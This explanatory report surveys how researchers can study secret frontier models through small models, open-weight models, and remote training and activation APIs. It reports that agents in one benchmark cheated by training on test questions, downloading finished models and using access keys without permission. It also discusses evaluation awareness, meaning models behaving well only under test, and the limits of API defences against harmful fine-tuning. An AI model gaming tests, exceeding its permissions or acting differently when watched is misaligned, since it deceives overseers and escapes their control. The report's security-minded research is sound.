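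Wang and colleagues found that rankings of pre-training data were more fragile. They compared 23 data recipes on small models with 70 to 125 million parameters, then on larger models whose settings they tuned separately for each recipe. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the small and larger models (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) stayed below 0.75. A slight change in the learning rate could reverse the order of two recipes on the same small model.

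The proposed explanation is that each dataset has its own best learning rate, so a comparison at one fixed rate partly measures which dataset suits that rate. With very small steps, the outcome depends mainly on whether the data push the weights in a useful direction at all. Using learning rates ten to a hundred times smaller than usual raised the correlation above 0.92. This change is easy to make, and although the small models perform worse, they become better guides to how datasets will compare on larger models.

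For some training choices, the best option changes with model size, however carefully researchers tune. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) deals with how many times to repeat a limited dataset. With text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions worked better than 24 for a model with 35 million parameters, but 24 worked clearly better for one with 80 million. Bigger models can memorise more, so they plausibly gain less from additional passes.

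Small-model results have a worse record in architecture research, partly because few of the ideas work in the first place. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 published changes to the transformer, the standard design for language models. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two raised benchmark scores by clearly more than chance, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion in all three attempts. Seven changes that helped at least slightly at the smaller size also helped at the larger, but their ranking was scrambled. The gains at the smaller size were all under one percentage point, so noise could easily have changed the ranking.

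One failed change raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut benchmark accuracy by 16 points, so a researcher who checked only the loss would have accepted it.

The evidence is mixed on whether post-training results from small models hold for larger ones. Post-training turns a pre-trained model into an assistant or trains it in a skill. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods on school mathematics problems. Of the five methods tested at both 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, simple imitation of correct solutions ranked first at the smaller size and last at the larger. SimPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, went from last to first.

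This reversal is extreme, but much of it reflects formatting. Li's main scores count an answer only if it is in the required format. With lenient marking, SimPO's lead at 7 billion parameters shrinks from 9.4 points to about 0.6, by Li's figures. Li also trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, for the largest models, but trained the smaller ones in full. A check at 3 billion parameters suggested that this made little difference.

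Forecasts have worked better for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for its successes. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate over the course of training, which let them estimate the ceiling where the rate would level off. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time closely matched the results over the next 50,000. Some methods that led early had low ceilings and later fell behind, as their curves had predicted.

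These forecasts use the first part of a run to predict the rest of it, so a company forecasting a frontier model's run would have to do that first part inside the enclave. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) is more relevant to the lower tier because it used measurements on models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to closely predict how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn.

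Stopping a run early also saves money, but it works only for some questions. Magnusson and colleagues found that partly trained models were as good a guide to choosing training data as finished models that had used the same computing power. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimisers could change late in training, when the learning rate falls, so researchers who compare them at an early checkpoint may choose the wrong one.

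None of these ranking studies includes a frontier model, and the 80% success rate in *DataDecide* is for a less than sevenfold increase in model size. That rate is too low to justify choosing a single winner for an expensive run, but it is good enough to narrow forty candidates to five. Researchers can then compare those five at a larger size inside the enclave and do the rest of the work outside it.

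### Behaviour that small models lack

Researchers can use a small model in place of a large one only to study behavior that the small model also shows. For example, safety researchers want to know whether a model can tell a test from real use, because a model that can tell the difference might behave well only during tests.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measures how well open models distinguish test transcripts from real ones. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer scored close to that, so a researcher studying a one-billion-parameter model would have found almost none of this ability. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, below a human baseline of 0.819.

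It is also unclear whether results from smaller models can predict evaluation awareness in larger ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports predictable scaling across 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but it excluded the Qwen models because their results looked anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) includes Qwen 2.5 and finds no smooth rise. The score peaks at 0.792 for the 3-billion-parameter model and drops to 0.690 at 7 billion. In the Gemma 2 family, it falls steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion.

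These last scores come from a classifier that reads the model's activations, not from the model's answers. That may be why even a model with half a billion parameters scored 0.711. A model can apparently contain information about being tested without using it when asked.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that post-training mattered more than size. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by up to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.07. If this holds for frontier models, two models of equal size from different companies could differ widely, so each company would have to test its own models.

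The same problem applies to more dangerous behaviour. Small models presumably lack the skill to carry out anything like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so nobody could have discovered a tendency towards such behaviour by watching them.

### Open-weight models in the lower tier

The lower tier can include large, capable models. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so copying these open-weight models isn't theft. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the research group Epoch AI's index of overall model capability.

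Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks whose questions are public, but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't train on. Even so, a model ten months behind is a far better stand-in for a frontier model than one with a hundredth of the parameters. A researcher can read its weights, change its code every hour and check whether a finding holds in a strong model before asking for time in the enclave.

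Much post-training research already happens on open models. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours and a single processor to improve an open model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, raised a model's score on a programming test from 0% to 37.3% in a little over nine hours. It rewrote its training script after a run timed out and fixed a missing file. The agent used a strong model to do research on a small one, so it never needed access to frontier weights.

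Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or finding access keys and using them without permission. Open models can also be dangerous tools. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. The lower tier doesn't need to protect such models from theft, but it still needs the confined machines described earlier.

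Open models also affect how long a company should guard its own older models. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, a criminal gains little by stealing the company's. The company could then move its model to the lower tier without adding much risk of misuse, although this would expose the model's architecture to more people.

An open model does not share a company's architecture, so engineers who want to speed up that architecture still need an early checkpoint or a small model of the same design. An open model also lacks the company's private training. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) lists reinforcement learning on feedback from live users as a potential advantage of closed developers.

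*How far behind are open models?* measures how far open models lag behind closed models that companies already offer to customers. Companies have stronger models in testing, such as the main OpenAI model behind the July 2026 break-in. Researchers who need to know how such a model behaves, or whether a training method works on it, have to run their experiments on that model.

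## Fine-tuning and sampling through an API

A researcher who has to train the frontier model itself can do so without its weights if the company runs the training on its own servers and takes instructions through an API, a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. Earlier fine-tuning services worked this way but were too rigid for most research. A customer of OpenAI's service uploaded examples, and OpenAI trained the model on them with its own algorithm. That is enough for a shop that wants a chatbot to sound like its staff, but not for a researcher inventing a training method, who needs to change the algorithm.

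Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched Tinker in October 2025. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the researcher writes the training program and runs it on a computer without AI processors. Whenever the program needs the model, it sends a request to the company's servers, which do that piece of computation. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy estimated that users keep about 90% of their control over the algorithm and avoid about 90% of the trouble with infrastructure, VentureBeat reported. Shlegeris, in his Redwood Research post, thought researchers would want such an interface even if they could access the weights directly. Redwood had early access to Tinker in return for bug reports and the use of its name in the launch announcement.

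Tinker's customers train open-weight models, but the same requests would work equally well with a model whose weights are secret. Some companies may already use an API this way. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the product as the post-training API that frontier labs use internally. Shlegeris had guessed that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at those labs run scripts on the machines that hold the weights. Both could be right, since a lab can have a good API that most of its staff don't use. Former OpenAI leaders run Thinking Machines and would know what OpenAI used, but the description comes from a product announcement and doesn't name any lab.

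### What each call does

The researcher opens a session by naming a base model. She then needs mainly four calls, which Thinking Machines documents in *TrainingClient* and its companion pages.

With `forward_backward`, a researcher sends a batch of examples and the name of the loss that training should reduce. Each example contains a sequence of tokens and any other data the loss requires, such as the target token that should come next at each position. The server runs the model on the tokens and computes the loss, then the gradient for every weight being trained. It stores the gradient and returns the loss and the log-probability of each target token, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. For example, a probability of 0.5 becomes −0.69.

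If the server held the taxi-fare model, she would send a ride of one kilometre, the true fare of 5 and the words "squared error". The server would store the two gradients and return only the prediction and the error. Thinking Machines' reference also lists gradients among the results, but a company with a secret model could leave them out, because only the server needs them for the next step.

She calls `optim_step` with optimiser settings, such as the learning rate. The server uses the stored gradient to change the weights and returns a confirmation. In the taxi model, a learning rate of 0.01 would change the weights to 1.94 and 2.96, and she would see neither number. She can also call `forward_backward` several times before `optim_step`. The server then adds the gradients, which lets her build a large batch from small ones.

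She calls `sample` with a prompt, the number of replies she wants and limits such as a maximum length. The server generates the replies and returns their tokens, with log-probabilities if she needs them. To sample from the version she has just trained, she first has the server send the new weights to the machines that generate text.

The researcher calls `save_state` with a name, and the server writes a checkpoint to its own storage and returns an address that works only inside the service. She can later pass that address to a loading call to continue training from that point, with or without the optimiser's running averages.

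### A reinforcement learning loop

The invented researcher from the tiered environment wanted a model to stop abandoning correct answers when a user wrongly objects. She could train it by reinforcement learning with the following loop, written here in simplified Python:

```python
for step in range(1000):
    sampler = trainer.save_weights_and_get_sampling_client()
    batch = []
    for question in pick_questions(64):
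        replies = sampler.sample(question, 4, limits)
        rewards = [kept_answer(r) for r in replies]
        average = sum(rewards) / 4
        for r, reward in zip(replies, rewards):
            batch.append(example(question, r, reward - average))
    trainer.forward_backward(batch, "importance_sampling")
    trainer.optim_step(adam_settings)
trainer.save_state("stands-firm")
```

Each question ends with a wrong objection, and the server generates four replies to it. Her own function, `kept_answer`, gives a reply 1 point if the model kept the correct answer and 0 if it gave in. If the model keeps the answer in three replies and gives in once, the average score is 0.75. A reply's advantage is its score minus this average, so it is 0.25 for each of the three replies and -0.75 for the fourth. The server then makes the tokens of replies with a positive advantage more likely and those of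 replies with a negative advantage less likely. If the model had kept the answer in all four replies, every advantage would be zero and it would learn nothing from the question.

The importance-sampling loss multiplies each token's advantage by p/q, where q is the token's probability when the model wrote the reply and p is its probability now. If q was 0.20 and p is 0.22, the ratio is 1.1. The two should be equal right after an update, but they differ slightly even when the weights are identical, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model round numbers differently. Fireworks' *Own your intelligence*, the announcement of a competing training service, warns that these small differences can make the reward collapse while everything appears to be working. A researcher with her own script could look for the cause in both programs, but a researcher using an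 API depends on the provider to keep them consistent.

She controls everything else in the loop. Her reward function could be a simple rule, a second model that grades the replies, or an hour-long test in a simulated office, and she can rewrite it as often as she likes because it runs separately from the weights. In the tiered environment she waited two days for reviewers to approve thirty lines of penalty code, but with the API she would put the penalty in the reward and start at once.

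### Supervised and preference training

Supervised training, which teaches the model to imitate good replies, uses the same calls except for sampling. The researcher sends each prompt with its ideal reply and chooses the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the negative log-probabilities of the tokens. As Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* explains, she gives each prompt token a weight of 0 and each reply token a weight of 1, so that the model learns to write replies rather than prompts. If the model gives the three tokens of a short reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 0.11 + 2.30 = 3.10, and most of the gradient comes from the token with probability 0.1.

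In preference training, someone compares two replies to the same prompt and the model is trained to favour the better one, so the loss must cover both replies at once. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply and subtracts the same measure for the rejected one to get a margin. The loss shrinks as the margin grows. If the preferred reply has gone from −22 to −20 and the rejected one from −24 to −25, the margin is 2 − (−1) = 3. DPO multiplies the margin by a setting such as 0.1, giving 0.3, and the loss is ln(1 + e^−0.3), or about 0.55.

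Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes how Tinker can train with this loss without running the researcher's formula on the server. The server runs the model and returns the log-probabilities. The researcher's machine computes the loss and its derivative with respect to each log-probability, which in this example is −0.043 for the preferred reply and 0.043 for the rejected one. It sends those derivatives back with the signs reversed, as weights for an ordinary cross-entropy loss. A second pass on the server then produces exactly the gradient of the DPO loss. The same method works for any smooth function of the log-probabilities, and the server receives only tokens and numbers.

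The *Tinker Cookbook*, Thinking Machines' library of ready-made programs, uses these calls for supervised training, reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, DPO, three-stage training on human feedback, tool use, games between several models, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

### RAND's two calls

Tinker's calls differ from the forward and backward calls RAND proposed in 2024 mainly in the data they exchange. RAND's calls send and return long lists of numbers for every token, including embedding vectors, which represent tokens inside a model. A Tinker user sends tokens and normally gets back one log-probability for each.

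RAND's calls would return about 10,000 times as much data as Tinker's. One step of the loop above covers 64 questions with four replies each, or 76,800 tokens at 300 tokens per reply. At four bytes per log-probability, Tinker's `forward_backward` returns about 0.3 megabytes. If the final layer and the input vectors each have 10,000 numbers per token, stored in two bytes each, RAND's forward call would return about 1.5 gigabytes and its backward call the same amount again. Over a thousand steps, Tinker's version would return about 0.3 gigabytes and RAND's about 3 terabytes, enough to exhaust almost any output limit. Under either design, the replies themselves would add roughly as much data as Tinker's log-probabilities.

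The API calls RAND described would let a researcher do more. With a gradient for the inputs, she could train the input vectors themselves or place her own network in front of the model. With the whole final layer, she could write a loss that depends on every possible next token. This access would also be more useful to a thief, which is presumably one reason RAND reserved the calls for trusted researchers. RAND's description is only a few sentences long and doesn't specify how a company would handle the optimiser or saved checkpoints.

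A company that wants Tinker's design today could build on existing systems. Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten run services with the same or very similar API calls, and Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026) describes a compatible system with an open-source server. *JoyNexus* (2026) applies the idea to models that control robots. But RAND wants code that touches the weights to use as little outside software as possible, so a company protecting a frontier model would probably have to rewrite much of what it borrowed.

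### Adapters

The weights that Tinker trains are not the base model's own. The server leaves those unchanged and trains a LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation). Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. For each matrix W, LoRA uses

W′ = W + γBA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W is 10,000 by 10,000, it contains 100 million numbers. At rank 32, B is 10,000 by 32 and A is 32 by 10,000, so each contains 320,000 numbers. The adapter has 640,000 in total, or 0.64% of the original.

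Multiplying B by A gives a 10,000 by 10,000 grid, so the adapter can change every entry of W, but not independently. At rank 1, every row of the grid is a multiple of the same row. Each additional rank adds one more pattern that the rows can combine. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

Many researchers can share one server because the base weights stay fixed. The server multiplies everyone's inputs by those weights in one large batch, then adds the small correction from each person's adapter. If everyone trained the full weights, each would need a separate copy of the model. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* compares the arrangement to a single large training run shared by many adapters, often from different users. MinT gives each trainer one adapter at a time and swaps them quickly. For three reinforcement learning runs, *MinT* reports that sharing cut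 the total time from 3,081 to 1,736 seconds on a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 10,130 to 7,008 seconds on one with 30 billion, without raising peak memory.

Tinker lets customers download their adapters, which is harmless when anyone can get the base model. A company with a secret model should remove the download call. Each adapter has matrices as tall and as wide as the ones it modifies, so the file reveals the number and shapes of the model's matrices, which are a good part of the architecture. An adapter is also small enough to smuggle out. MinT measured one at 252 mebibytes for a model whose weights take up 8 gigabytes. A stolen adapter can't be run without the base model, but anyone who later obtained the base could combine the two to get the tuned version. If adapters exist only on the server, every use of them goes through calls that the company can log.

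### When an adapter is good enough

Researchers would keep asking for the weights if adapters learned much worse than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports the best-known test of this, using open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The team varied the adapter rank from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate for each setting. On instruction-following and reasoning data, high-rank adapters learned about as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first and then slowed down, apparently because they had reached their capacity.

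The article cites two rules of thumb that give a rough idea of when this happens. A network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and text contains about 1 bit per token that the model can't already predict. By Thinking Machines' count, a rank-256 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 700 million parameters, so a rank-32 adapter has about 88 million and can store about 175 million bits, or 175 million tokens of text. This should be a cautious estimate, since useful learning rarely requires a model to memorise its data. It is more than enough for most fine-tuning sets but far too small for pre-training, which uses trillions of tokens.

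Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity. Each attempt at a problem earns a single reward, which supplies about one bit of information however long the reply. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, for a total of about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the same Llama model has about 3 million parameters, and it matched full fine-tuning. This argument assumes one reward per attempt, as is usual in reinforcement learning. A method that learned from every step of a reply would take in more information.

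LoRA adapters also need the right settings. Their best learning rate was about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning, so a researcher who reuses her full fine-tuning rate will underestimate LoRA. Adapters did poorly when attached only to the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and not to the layers that process each token separately and contain most of the weights. In some experiments they also did worse than full fine-tuning with large batches, and a higher rank did not help.

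Thinking Machines sells a service that trains only adapters, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Work from 2026 mostly supports the result for reinforcement learning. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) calls LoRA "surprisingly competitive" in that setting and cites a study of human-feedback training in which it matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) extends reinforcement learning to adapters with fewer than 10,000 parameters, where most earlier work used 10,000 to 10 million.

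*SRPO* (2026) trains a model to reflect on its failed attempts. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a rank-128 LoRA adapter reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning scored 73.3%, so the gap was about 1.6 percentage points, or half a problem on a 30-problem test. The paper also cites an earlier finding that LoRA lagged full fine-tuning by 13% after large-scale supervised training.

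*Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), however, describes a persistent gap between adapters and full fine-tuning. It argues that only some parts of the model lose performance under a low-rank update, and proposes training those parts in full and the rest through adapters. A server could offer this mixture too, but the fully trained parts would differ from user to user and would be harder to share.

This evidence makes adapters a reasonable default for reinforcement learning and for supervised training on modest datasets. The main reinforcement learning experiments used models with 8 billion parameters. Adapter capacity should be less of a problem on a frontier model, since larger matrices give a larger adapter at the same rank, but a company would still want to compare adapters with full fine-tuning on its own model before making adapters standard.

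### Training every weight remotely

Shlegeris expected that the same interface could easily train a model's full weights, but without the shared batches. Companies have since built this. Fireworks' *Full parameter RL tuning* describes a preview in which customers set the LoRA rank to 0 and use Tinker-style calls to update the whole model. Fireworks now sells adapter training on shared machines and full training on dedicated ones, which fits his prediction about batching. Together AI's *API Reference* lists a call that opens either a LoRA session or a full-weight session. Tinker still trains only adapters.

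With full training, the machines that generate samples need a new copy of the whole model after each update. Fireworks sends only the compressed difference between the old and new weights, and reports that this reduces the data sent by up to a factor of ten. Inside a company, that traffic would stay in the zone that holds the weights. The researcher's program would look the same, and she would gain no additional access.

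Full training uses more memory and computation than training a LoRA adapter. It must store gradients and the optimiser's running averages for every weight, so according to Thinking Machines it usually needs about ten times as many processors as sampling from the same model. Training an adapter needs only slightly more than sampling does. For a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, full training takes about 300 million multiplications per token: 100 million to run the matrix forward, 100 million to pass the gradient back through it and 100 million to calculate how its entries should change. With a rank-32 adapter, LoRA replaces the last 100 million with about 2 million, so the total is about 202 million, roughly two thirds of the total for full training.

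Access to full training could therefore depend on budget. A company could give everyone adapter training by default and grant full training to projects that have shown they need it, without letting either group read the weights.

### Speed

Remote training adds delays that local training doesn't have. Tinker's servers work in fixed rounds. In late 2025, Thinking Machines' *Async and Futures* put their length at about 10 seconds, though they may have become shorter since. A program that waits for the result of `forward_backward` before sending `optim_step` takes three rounds per step, because it misses the round in between, while a program that sends both requests together takes one. With 10-second rounds, 1,000 steps take more than eight hours the first way and less than three the second. A small batch takes as long as a large one because the round doesn't end early, and Thinking Machines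 warns that a request that normally takes a minute can take much longer when the system is busy.

Custom losses, such as the one for DPO, take more computation than built-in losses because the server has to run the model forward twice. With an adapter, a forward pass and a backward pass take about the same computation, so a second forward pass raises the total from two units of work to three. Thinking Machines also gives a figure of 1.5 times the computation, and says the step can take up to three times as long because of how the server schedules it.

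These delays matter less in reinforcement learning, where most of the time goes into generating replies. *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, Hugging Face's review of open-source training software, makes this point about the company's own trainer, and Fireworks makes it about large-scale training in general. If the replies for one step take five minutes, 20 seconds of waiting adds about 7%. Supervised training has no such long stage, so the delays make a carelessly written program lose most of its speed.

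Adapters also save time when the newly trained version moves to the machines that generate text. On the 4-billion-parameter model, MinT loaded an adapter in 0.04 seconds, while merging the adapter into a full checkpoint and loading that took 72 seconds. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the times were 46 and 402 seconds. But the merged models then generated text faster, at 20.6 tokens per second against 15.6 on the smaller model and 6.9 against 5.7 on the larger, so the adapter's advantage shrinks as replies get longer.

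All these figures compare ways of running a remote service, but Shlegeris asked whether a remote service is less efficient than a well-written script running directly on the same processors. He did not know the answer. Round trips reduce the service's efficiency, while shared batches increase it. For a company with hundreds of researchers running small experiments at irregular hours, a shared service is probably more efficient, because most of their private machines would otherwise stand idle much of the time. A single training run that fills a data centre has no other jobs to share batches with, and a team of engineers would want to tune every part of its code.

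Remote training appears to work at a fairly large scale. MinT has run reinforcement learning on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, though on a simple number puzzle. Harvey, a legal software company that Fireworks lists as a customer, trained the newer Kimi K3 on long legal tasks and raised the share of tasks the model passed completely from 10.8% to 19.7%.

### Limits of the calls

Researchers can't express every algorithm in these calls. Custom losses can use only the log-probabilities of chosen tokens, and Baseten states the same restriction for its own service. Tinker lets researchers list several candidate tokens at each position, such as the four answer letters of a multiple-choice question, which is enough for some algorithms. A loss that compares two models over their entire vocabularies would need far more data, and a loss on the model's activations needs a different kind of access.

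Tinker's optimiser is also fixed. Its `optim_step` runs Adam, and researchers can change Adam's settings but not its formula. Someone working on a new optimiser would have to persuade the provider to add it or, as Shlegeris suggested for this kind of research, work on a small model. The same applies to architecture changes. A company can extend its API when enough researchers ask for the same thing, as Thinking Machines offers to do with custom losses that prove generally useful.

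The interface also limits what researchers, including AI agents, can do by stealth. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), described how Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a smaller model. Inkling wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training plans and corrected its own mistakes. The work took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426. An agent doing such work through an API would have to break into the server to copy the weights, and Shlegeris considered the servers much easier to defend than weights that researchers can load.

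An agent or a person can still misuse permitted calls. Harmful fine-tuning through such an API is hard to catch by checking training examples one at a time. Davies, Winsor and colleagues call this limitation fundamental in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*.

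## Reading and changing activations through an API

The API calls that train and sample a model return little besides tokens and log-probabilities. To learn how the model arrived at an answer, a researcher needs its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. A script on the machine that holds the weights can read any of them, but an API provides only those the company has chosen to offer.

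Most requests concern the residual stream, the long vector that a transformer keeps for each token. Every layer reads that vector and adds its result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Suppose the vector has only three numbers and reaches layer 40 as (0.5, −1.0, 1.2). If layer 40 computes (0, 0, 0.8), layer 41 receives (0.5, −1.0, 2.0).

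An activation request names a layer, a token position and an action. The server can save the vector at that point and return a copy. It can also add another vector, supplied by the researcher, and let the model continue from the changed value. With invented names, the two calls might look like this:

```python
reply, h = model.sample(prompt, save=(40, "last token"))
reply = model.sample(prompt, add=(40, "every token", 4 * v))
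```

### A probe for correct answers

The hypothetical researcher who wants a model to stand by its correct answers also wants to know what happens inside it when it gives in to a user's wrong objection. The objection may have changed the model's estimate of which answer is right, or the model may be going along with the user despite that estimate. She can investigate this with a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates some fact from an activation vector, in this case whether an answer is correct.

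She prepares 4,000 questions, each followed by an answer, and makes half of the answers wrong. The server runs the model on each one and saves the layer-40 vector at the last token of the answer. If a vector has 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, it takes up 20 kilobytes, and the whole set takes up 80 megabytes. She does the rest on her own machine. The probe has one weight for each number in the vector h, plus a constant b:

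p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h means multiplying each weight by the matching number in h and adding up the results. For example, if h is (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), w is (1, 0.5, 0.8) and b is −0.6, then w·h + b = 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. This makes p, the probe's estimated probability that the answer is correct, 0.73. If the answer is correct, one training step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises p to 0.76.

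A probe with 10,000 weights can fit almost any labels on 4,000 examples, even random ones, so the researcher trains it on 3,000 and tests it on the other 1,000. If it does well on those, she applies it to conversations in which the model gave in. If the probe still rates the original answer as correct, the model's activations contain the information that the answer was right, but the model may not have used it.

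To find out what affects the model's behaviour, she has to change the activations. She averages the vectors from conversations in which the model stood firm, subtracts the average of the vectors from conversations in which it gave in, and has the server add a multiple of the difference while the model writes. If the model now stands firm more often, that direction in the residual stream influences what it does. This technique is called activation steering. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) gives a similar example for instruction-following, using the difference between activations with and without an instruction in the prompt as the steering vector.

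Both experiments need only the save and add actions. Existing tools allow much more, and they differ in whose code runs on the machine with the weights.

### Garcon: the researcher's own code

By 2021, Anthropic's largest models no longer fitted on one computer, so its researchers could not just load them in a notebook to inspect them. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool they built instead. A researcher started a server by giving it a name and the location of a checkpoint. The server determined how many processors the model needed, and the researcher connected to it from a notebook.

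Garcon gave names to points inside the model. A researcher wrote a Python function, called a hook, attached it to one of these points and sent it to the server. Whenever the model reached that point, the hook received the activations there. It could save them, calculate something from them, or return a changed version for the model to continue with. For example, a researcher could set one neuron to zero to see how the model behaved without it. Researchers could also run the model backwards with a loss of their own to get gradients.

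Garcon's server accepted any Python code and ran it in the same processes that ran the model. Garcon also had a command that returned any weight matrix by name, and Elhage and colleagues noted that a researcher could just as well download the weights from storage. Anyone who could connect therefore had direct access to the weights. Garcon was built for convenience, with only about 1,000 lines of code. The interpretability team came to use it for essentially all its work, even on models small enough for a notebook, because the server was already running and they didn't have to wait for the model to load.

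Several people could connect to one Garcon server, but nothing stopped one user's code from interfering with another's. A team of academic researchers later considered such sharing unsafe. Giving every researcher a separate copy of a large model avoids the problem but is expensive.

### NNsight and NDIF: a graph of permitted operations

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), a team led from Northeastern University, wanted many researchers to share one copy of a large open-weight model, since most could not run such models themselves. In *NNsight and NDIF*, they surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. They built NNsight, a library for the researcher's own computer, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs the models.

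In the 2024 design, the researcher writes what looks like ordinary Python, and NNsight records it as a graph instead of running it. Each node in the graph is an operation, such as adding two vectors or taking an average, and the links show which values go into it. Links called getters copy values from the model's computation into the graph, and links called setters put changed values back. NNsight writes the graph to a text format and sends it to NDIF, which carries out the operations at the right moments as the model runs.

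Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the prompt "The truth is the". The graph sets three neurons in layer 16 to 10 and saves the output. This change makes the model produce the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". A valid graph has no loops. For example, a value from layer 20 cannot change layer 16 in the same run, because the model has already computed layer 16.

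A server can check a graph of operations much more easily than a program. The researcher chooses the operations, and the server's own code performs them. NNsight supported the 217 basic operations on arrays of numbers in PyTorch, the library that most researchers use. These operations give a user no obvious way to open a file or a network connection, whereas a Garcon hook could do either.

This list would still allow too much for a secret model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed their restrictions mainly to stop users from damaging a shared model. A graph could include weight updates and training loops, and users worked with a copy of the parameters, which kept the original intact but would not stop a thief from taking the copy. NNsight also needs a version of the model without its weights on the researcher's machine, which reveals the architecture. The team argued that companies with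 secret models could adopt the design. That seems right, but a company would first have to remove every operation that can take a weight as input and then check what users could do by combining the remaining operations.

To measure speed, the team used activation patching, in which a researcher saves an activation from one sentence, inserts it while the model processes another, and sees how the answer changes. When run locally on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, NNsight and three other libraries had times within about 6% of one another. Running the same experiment on NDIF added a roughly constant delay, regardless of model size. For models from 3 billion parameters to 66 billion, the largest tested, NDIF was faster than a computing node reserved for one researcher. Researchers using NDIF also didn't have to wait for the model to load, which takes time almost in proportion to its size.

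NDIF changes activations on the server, whereas Petals, an older system for sharing large models, sends them to the researcher's machine, which changes them and sends them back. The two systems were about equally fast when researchers only ran the model, but NDIF was much faster at patching because it avoided these transfers. The test connection carried about 60 megabytes per second. At that speed, vectors of 10,000 numbers for 32 sentences of 20 tokens would take about 0.2 seconds in each direction, and the transfer would have to be repeated for every layer the researcher changed.

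Users can now train a probe on NDIF with very little code. According to lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, they only need to name a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a layer and two sets of prompts, although lmprobe's developers have not fully tested the remote option.

NDIF has since moved away from the graph. By version 0.6.2, NDIF's *nnsight* captured the researcher's Python code and ran it directly, in a thread that paused until the model produced each activation. The November 2026 release of *nnsight* likewise lets users work with any internal value in ordinary Python. This is more flexible, but it requires the server to run code written by its users.

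The server software distinguishes between trusted and untrusted requests. According to NDIF's documentation from November 2026, trusted code runs inside the model's process, next to the weights. Untrusted code can run in a separate process created for each request, but some installation methods don't turn this on. NDIF warns that the separation is "not a security boundary". A server without authentication treats requests as trusted unless they are marked otherwise.

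These choices are sensible for open-weight models, but a company that used the same software to provide access to a secret model would have roughly the same security as Garcon.

### Fixed menus on fast inference engines

The narrowest design offers only the two calls from the start of this section. The researcher sends a layer number, token positions and perhaps a vector, but never any code. As with RAND's certified operations, the machine with the weights runs only the company's own reviewed software. The researcher learns the number of layers and the length of the vectors, but little else about the architecture.

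*vLLM-Lens*, published in a UK government code repository in 2026, comes close to this menu. It is a plug-in for vLLM, an open-source inference engine that generates text quickly by processing many requests in one batch. The plug-in lets a request save or add to residual-stream vectors, but not other activations.

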